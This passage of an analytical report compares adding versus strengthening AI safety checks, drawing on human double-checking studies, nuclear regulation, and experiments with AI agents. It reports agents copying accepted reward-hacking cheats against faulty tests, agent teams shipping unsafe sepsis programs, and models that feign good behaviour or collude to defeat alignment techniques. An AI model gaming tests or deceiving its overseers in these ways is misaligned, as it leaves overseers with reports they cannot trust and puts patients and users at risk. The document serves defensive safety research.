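Bunn says no public data show which curve is right. He considers the first less plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think effectiveness collapses at six guards. Guards can also be more effective in larger groups. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. Bunn suggests using mock attacks to measure how effectiveness changes with the number of guards.

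In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) turned Sagan's three reasons into a computer simulation. When some guards worked for the attackers, security fell as the force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made the insider problem worse. Extra risk-taking did not reverse the gains from adding guards, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but Ghaffarzadegan had no data on how real guards behave.

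### People who check after someone else

Experiments on double-checking do provide such data, and their results are more encouraging than Sagan's model. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search 320 noisy images for the letter E, a task that imitates looking for tumours in X-rays. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others were the first or second inspector in a pair.

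In the first experiment, the second inspector in each pair did not see what the first had found. Neither put in less effort than people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% that two independent solo inspectors would find together.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

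| Average per person | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They found about as many targets as the solo inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found 67% of the nine targets, compared with 36% for solo inspectors. But Cymek calculated the pairs' results by combining the results of people who had never seen each other's real marks. With about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate drop in effort.

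Some earlier experiments that Cymek reviews found clearer signs of shirking. People spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable reviewer, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had other work to do at the same time, second checkers who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less, while those who could not see them did not cut back. In another study, two people monitoring an automated system at the same time checked no more of its decisions between them than one person did alone.

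In that last result, the pair did no better than one person alone, but also no worse. Cymek mentions no experiment in which a pair detected less than one person did. The evidence that people relax when someone else is checking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that double-checking reduces detection.

### When the first check is automatic

People may also rely too heavily on a machine's verdict, which psychologists call automation bias. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. About half worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images, but five of the 24 defects in the last quarter had no mark.

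Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average and missed 15%, while those working after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. Yet both groups searched about the same area, took about the same time and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention. A company that monitors its reviewers by the time they spend on each case might not notice such a change.

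The robot would still have been worth having. In the last quarter it missed 21% of the defects, and the students missed 34% of the ones it missed. Together they therefore missed about 7%, half of what people missed alone, provided that nobody removed a correct mark. If the five defects were typical and the students trusted the robot just as much, it would have to miss about 45% of defects before using it made the results worse.

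The reviewers probably would not trust such a poor robot, judging by the document-checking experiment. The greater danger is a first stage that earns their trust and then gets worse, for example because a new kind of harmful request appears. The reviewers may keep relying on it until they notice its mistakes.

### Checking in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can also check less when they work in a team. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and the researchers compared it with a single agent doing the whole job. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to treat at least 95% of the patients with sepsis and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less,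 but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program would treat.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6, the two less capable models.

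Another model then read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though a team had nine agents that could have done them. Across the five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They assigned the team structures at random but only observed the testing, noticing and fixing, so they caution that the 84% does not prove these behaviours caused the gap.

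The next table shows how much each change raised the teams' safety scores, averaged over the models. The second task was to build a news recommender, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 points (not significant) | 4.3 points |
| A safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points (not significant) |
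| A safety document from the manager | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead closed the gap on average, though it did not help Opus 4.1. On the recommender task, appointing one hardly helped without the document. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing explained little of the gap on that task.

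In the experiments closest to a blocking chain, a reviewer (a separate agent, another coder or the manager) had to approve each coder's work. None of these arrangements reliably made teams perform as well as a single agent, even when reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system. Giving one agent responsibility and the power to fix problems worked better than adding approvals.

The testing records and the trials with reviewers concern checking, but the safety scores also depend on how the agents chose between two conflicting goals. A team may have scored low because it preferred to save money rather than because it overlooked a fault.

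### When agents copy a cheat

A check can also change how many harmful items arrive. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not.

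The main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This shows how one miss by the automatic check can lead to many more cheats, which the same check will then also accept. It does not show that any check's miss rate rose, because the agents were doing the same job and not reviewing one another.

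Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this.

Only one of the 17 experiments had an AI reviewer, which read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated themselves. A low miss rate does not limit how many agents try to cheat. If seeing rejected cheats raises the share of agents that cheat from 7% to 34%, about five times as many cheats get past a reviewer with the same miss rate. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record would stop the copying.

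Models differed greatly in how often they copied a cheat that the check had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. For gpt-5.6-luna, a warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of gpt-5.6-luna agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

### Violations that no single step commits

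Sometimes every stage does its own job correctly and the chain still fails. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe workflows in which each step complies with its own rule but the whole breaks the organisation's policy. One of their cases is an insurer that requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years:

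1. An AI agent reads the first document and correctly records losses of $210,000.
2. A check compares this figure with the $250,000 threshold and sends the account for an automatic quote.
3. Another agent reads a later document and correctly adds a claim of $75,000 from the same period.
4. The system issues the quote, although the losses now come to $285,000 and no manager has seen the account.

The check in the second step applied the right rule to a figure that wasn't final yet, and the agent in the third step had the final figure but no rule about managers.

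In another case, earlier steps change the information a check receives. The insurer's policy sends any application with three or more irregularities to a more senior person. An application arrives with four. One step corrects an address, another removes an apparent duplicate, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is defensible, but the check now counts only one irregularity and lets the application through. If the steps ran in a different order, a different one would bring the count below three, so it makes little sense to blame any one of them. Kurady and colleagues also describe purchases that are each small enough but together exceed a daily limit, and summaries that lose evidence as they pass from one step to the next.

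These cases are consistent with the best-stage limit, which compares how often the stages miss the same kind of harm. None of the insurer's steps checks for a breach of the overall policy, so each step misses 100% of those breaches, and so does the whole chain. A test that scored each step against its own rule would find no errors.

Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that examines the whole workflow. It records every event in order, rebuilds the state of the case from the original records, and checks each step and the overall policy. If every step passes but the whole fails, it reports the kind of violation. For the insurance account, it would add the $210,000 and $75,000 from the source documents before the quote became final, and alert a person that the total required a manager's review.

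A simpler fix for this case would be to run the threshold check last. Kurady and colleagues object that a workflow may have several such figures that become final at different steps. A last check with access to all the records could still compare each figure with its limit, but it would then do much the same work as their detector.

The detector depends on what the workflow keeps, so if a step deletes the irregularities it has dismissed, no later step can recount them. Some policies also require judgment, such as whether a discrepancy matters, and a detector that uses a similar language model may make the same mistake as the step it checks. Kurady and colleagues illustrate their design with constructed cases and do not measure how many violations it would catch.

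## Is it better to add a stage or to strengthen one, and how can this be tested?

In a blocking chain, adding a stage is better than strengthening an existing one if the new stage catches enough of what the existing one misses. In an escalation chain, adding a stage cannot raise recall unless it gives items a second way into the chain, so making the weakest stage more sensitive usually helps most.

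### The choice in a blocking chain

Suppose a company has a classifier that misses 20% of harmful requests and can afford one improvement. It can upgrade the classifier so that it misses only 5%, or add a second check that also misses 20%. By the correlation formula, the two checks together miss

$$0.04 + 0.16\,r,$$

which is less than 5% only if the miss correlation $r$ is below 0.0625. In other words, the new check has to catch more than three-quarters of the requests that the classifier misses. It catches 80% of harmful requests overall, so it can do only slightly worse on the classifier's misses before the upgrade becomes the better choice.

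If the two checks were as correlated as the model judges Yang compared (0.33 to 0.60), they would miss 9.3% to 13.6%, so the upgrade would clearly be better. If they were only as correlated as the rule layer and a judge (−0.03 to 0.05), they would miss 3.5% to 4.8%, slightly less than the upgraded classifier. Overlap was greater within single collections, though it was not statistically significant. With that much overlap, the two checks would miss 5.5% to 8.2%, so the data do not settle whether a filter and a judge would beat the upgrade.

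More generally, suppose an upgrade would cut the existing stage's miss rate from $m$ to $m'$, and a new stage would miss a share $q$ of what the existing stage misses. Adding the new stage is better when

$$q < \frac{m'}{m}.$$

In the example, $m'/m$ is 25%. If the classifier already missed only 5% and the best available upgrade would reduce that to 4%, the ratio would be 80%, and a new stage would need to catch just over a fifth of the remaining misses. So if upgrades help less and less as a stage improves, even a mediocre new stage eventually becomes the better choice.

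False alarms can reverse the result. Suppose the classifier, its upgrade and the new check each flag 2% of harmless requests, and the two checks' false alarms are independent. The pair then stops nearly 4% of harmless requests, twice as many as the upgraded classifier. To bring that rate back to 2%, engineers have to make both checks less sensitive. If that raises each check's miss rate from 20% to 25%, the pair misses 6.25% of harmful requests even when the misses are independent. The pair would miss fewer than the upgraded classifier only if the correlation between the two checks' misses were below −0.067.

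A common cause of failure changes the comparison only if it affects one option more than the other. An outage that disables both options leaves the break-even correlation at 0.0625. But suppose the two checks depend on one cloud service and the upgraded classifier does not. If more than about 1% of harmful requests arrive while the service is down, the pair misses more of them overall than the upgraded classifier does, even if the two checks' misses are otherwise independent.

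When a chain already misses very little, removing a common cause of failure may help more than adding or strengthening a stage. Suppose a chain misses 0.5% of harmful requests in normal operation, and another 1% get through because they arrive during outages of a service that every stage depends on, for a total of about 1.5%. Adding a stage that uses the same service and halves the ordinary misses would reduce the total to about 1.25%. Halving the share of requests that arrive during outages would reduce it to about 1%.

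### The choice in an escalation chain

If the first stage of an escalation chain forwards 60% of harmful requests, and a model judge flags 90% of those it receives, the chain's recall is 54%.

| Change | Recall of the chain |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| The first stage forwards 70%, and the judge still flags 90% of what it receives | 63% |
| The judge becomes perfect | 60% |
| A third stage after the judge confirms 95% of the judge's flags | 51.3% |
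| A second detector beside the first stage also forwards 60%, with independent misses | 75.6% |

Raising the first stage's recall by ten points helps more than perfecting the judge if the judge flags more than six in ten of the additional requests that reach it. It may flag fewer, because requests that the first stage used to miss may be hard for the judge too. Improving the judge would usually help more if it were the weak stage, but the first stage is often the weak one because companies choose it for its low cost.

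The last row shows how adding a stage can help an escalation chain. The new detector runs alongside the first stage, and a flag from either is enough to escalate, as with OpenAI's topic classifiers. This sends more traffic to the judge.

### The dispute over layers

Defence in depth means relying on several safeguards, so that people stay safe if some fail. The best-known picture is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

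Supporters of adding stages argue that no single safeguard is reliable enough to depend on. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide completely, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than the single technique. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that disables all ten (a beta factor of 10%), the ten fail together at least 1% of the time, so they are no more reliable than the single technique.

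Another argument for layers is that some dangers can be detected only at a certain moment. In the example of the caregiver robot, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out that a check can compare the robot's plan with its instructions before it sets out. But only the robot's sensors can show that a room is closed, and a resident may step into its path after that. Improving the plan check could not catch these last two problems. This is a good reason to check at several moments, but the three layers do not back each other up, because each checks for a different problem.

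OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives arguments for and against adding layers. Layers can help because the first improvements to any defence are often the easiest, people with different skills can work on different layers, and a layer that fails may still delay an attacker or raise the alarm. But a capable opponent may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop government hackers who know of unpublished software flaws. Extra layers also make a system more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes a mistake in the safety argument harder to notice. For an AI far more capable than people, OscarD would prefer one strong argument that others can check step by step to many vaguer ones, but concedes that such a strong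 argument is hard to find.

A commenter compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank. Another replied from a safety engineering viewpoint that the Swiss cheese model is not a reason to use weak barriers, and that even someone with an excellent barrier should have a second one. OscarD answered that a limited budget forces a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

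Both points are sound. Adding a blocking stage cannot let more harm through if the other stages stay the same, but the money might have reduced harm more if spent elsewhere. In the example of the children, $q$ is 100%, since none of them can stop any tank. A designer who expects a capable opponent should therefore estimate $q$ on the attacks that defeat the existing stage, because a new stage that stops ordinary misuse may stop none of them.

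Layers can also give false confidence to designers who multiply miss rates and to reviewers who relax because other checks came first. Dung said in an interview with the magazine Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires of AI companies.

A reader of that article objected that studying whether failures are correlated is pointless, because an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together. This is a fair criticism of correlations measured on a fixed test, but shared weaknesses still matter because they make the adversary's work easier.

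### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai went on to ask which techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model gives the ratings, following written principles;
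- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that it will outperform its teacher;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals;
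- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, trains a better AI on the results, and repeats the process.

For each technique, they judged whether each of seven conditions would create a real chance of failure. The next table gives the entries in their summary.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
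| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad habit causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
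| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions, so Dung and Mai think it is risky to rely on these three alone. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition. They therefore recommend studying whether the two can work together, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. They also think that research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over one that fails less often but in the same circumstances.

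The comparison is based on reasoning from the literature, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory and uncertain. Some entries also conflict with their own discussion. For example, the summary lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. Correcting those two entries would raise iterated amplification's count from two conditions to four, while representation engineering has two. The summary would then no longer support their conclusion that iterated amplification and Scientist AI have the fewest weaknesses.

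Even a correct table would not give a miss correlation, because two techniques might share five conditions that rarely occur, or only one that occurs all the time. Developers also cannot always combine the techniques, unlike the stages of a chain. Scientist AI and iterated amplification, for instance, depart from the way companies now train their models. Dung and Mai published the comparison in conference proceedings in July 2026 and describe it as a demonstration that such an analysis is possible.

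### A test procedure

A company choosing between adding a stage and strengthening one needs to know $q$, which cannot be calculated from the stages' separate miss rates. The following steps measure $q$ and then check for effects it leaves out.

1. Run every stage on the same harmful items and record each verdict separately, including deferrals to a human. Do the same with harmless items to see which false alarms overlap.
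2. Run each candidate for a new blocking stage on the items that the existing stages missed. The share it also misses is $q$. In an escalation chain, run the later stages on a sample of the harmful items that the first stage dropped, to find out whether forwarding more would help.
3. Send harmful items through the assembled chain, with its real thresholds, summaries and time limits, and have skilled attackers search for ways past it. Estimates from separate attacks were too low in most of the chains that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested.
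4. Make the stages' shared components fail on purpose and count what gets through.

The fourth step requires a list of what the stages share. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides shared weaknesses into four kinds. All four have plausible equivalents in AI checks:

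| Shared weakness in a nuclear plant | Possible equivalent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A common power or water supply | One cloud service for every check | Make the service time out |
| Equipment in the same place | One data centre | Disconnect it |
| The same principle of operation | One base model | Send harmful requests in slang or code that the model misreads |
| The same human error in design or maintenance | One policy text | Send harmful requests that outsiders chose without using the policy |

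### How many test items it takes

If none of $n$ independent harmful items gets past every stage, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. This is close to $3/n$, so 300 items without a joint miss support a limit of about 1%. Each joint miss that testers do find raises the number they need:

| Joint misses found | Items needed for a 1% limit | Items needed for a 0.1% limit |
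|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The test items have to be independent. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 300 requests, the test has 3,000 items, but a chain that misses one version of a request will often miss the others. If the results for two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides 3,000 by 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 545 independent items. A test with no misses then supports an upper limit of only about 0.55% on the miss rate. Tests of AI agents have a similar problem, because each step in a run depends on the earlier ones. A hundred steps from one run may provide little more evidence than a few separate runs.

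Testing a later stage only on the requests that earlier stages missed saves work when the later stage is expensive. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and passes them to a human reviewer. To support the claim that the two stages together miss at most 0.1%, the reviewer must catch all of about 300 requests that the classifier missed. The testers still need about 3,000 harmful requests to find those 300, but the reviewer reads only a tenth of them.

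Choosing between two similar options takes even larger tests. In the first example, the independent pair would miss about 40 of 1,000 harmful requests and the upgraded classifier about 50, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Testers would need about 6,700 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level if the two options' misses were unrelated, and fewer if they overlapped. A company with a smaller test might reasonably choose by cost or false alarms instead.

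All these limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test, not to requests that an attacker has searched for.

### Limits on credit in the nuclear and process industries

Safety engineers were also tempted to multiply failure rates, so their regulators limited how much reliability an operator may claim. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), an operator that uses backups should generally not claim fewer than one common cause failure per 100,000 demands (occasions on which the equipment has to act). For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Under the least strict of these limits, the lowest failure rate that could be claimed for Dung and Mai's ten independent techniques would be one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times the product of their individual failure rates.

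The limit is ONR's judgement of what current data and methods can support, and an operator with exceptionally good evidence may argue for a better figure. If the plant needs more reliability than one system may claim, the operator should provide at least two independent safety measures. More copies of the same equipment do not count as independent measures. In its draft revision of the principles, ONR explains that common cause failures limit the overall reliability, however many backups there are.

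According to the inspectors' guide, operators should, where practicable, avoid buying parts for different safety systems from the same subcontractor, so that the systems are independent even in their supply chains. ONR also warns that each extra pressure-relief valve is another valve that might open when it should not, which is equivalent to a false alarm in a blocking chain.

The process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for an individual protection layer. IEC 61511-1 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2003) allows a plant to count its ordinary control system as a layer, but the plant must assume that this layer reduces risk by less than a factor of ten unless the system meets the standard's stricter design rules. According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, this limit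 still applies.

The IEC standard leans towards adding a stage when the alternative is a single, extremely reliable system. It has four levels of reliability, each ten times as demanding as the one below. It tells designers to avoid relying on a single level-four function where they reasonably can, and to consider a safer process or more layers instead. A level-one and a level-two system may together replace a level-three system. Designers must also assess whether the layers could fail together, considering their independence, diversity and physical separation.

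*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires every protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, a layer must be able to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank therefore counts as a layer only if someone or something then stops the flow. By the same standard, a model that flags harmful requests counts as a layer only if someone or something acts on its flags.

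In the simplest version of the method, two safeguards that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. If a stuck gauge causes a tank to overfill, analysts give no credit to an alarm that relies on that gauge. They can claim partial independence only after a detailed study of how each part might fail. The British safety regulator reviewed early assessments and found that some had counted the benefit of human checks twice or ignored common cause failures.

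Applied strictly, the rule would give no separate credit to two model judges that run on one company's service. That would understate the benefit of Yang's second judge, because adding Haiku to Opus halved the misses. But a tenfold credit would overstate the benefit of even the rule layer, which cut misses by a factor of about eight.
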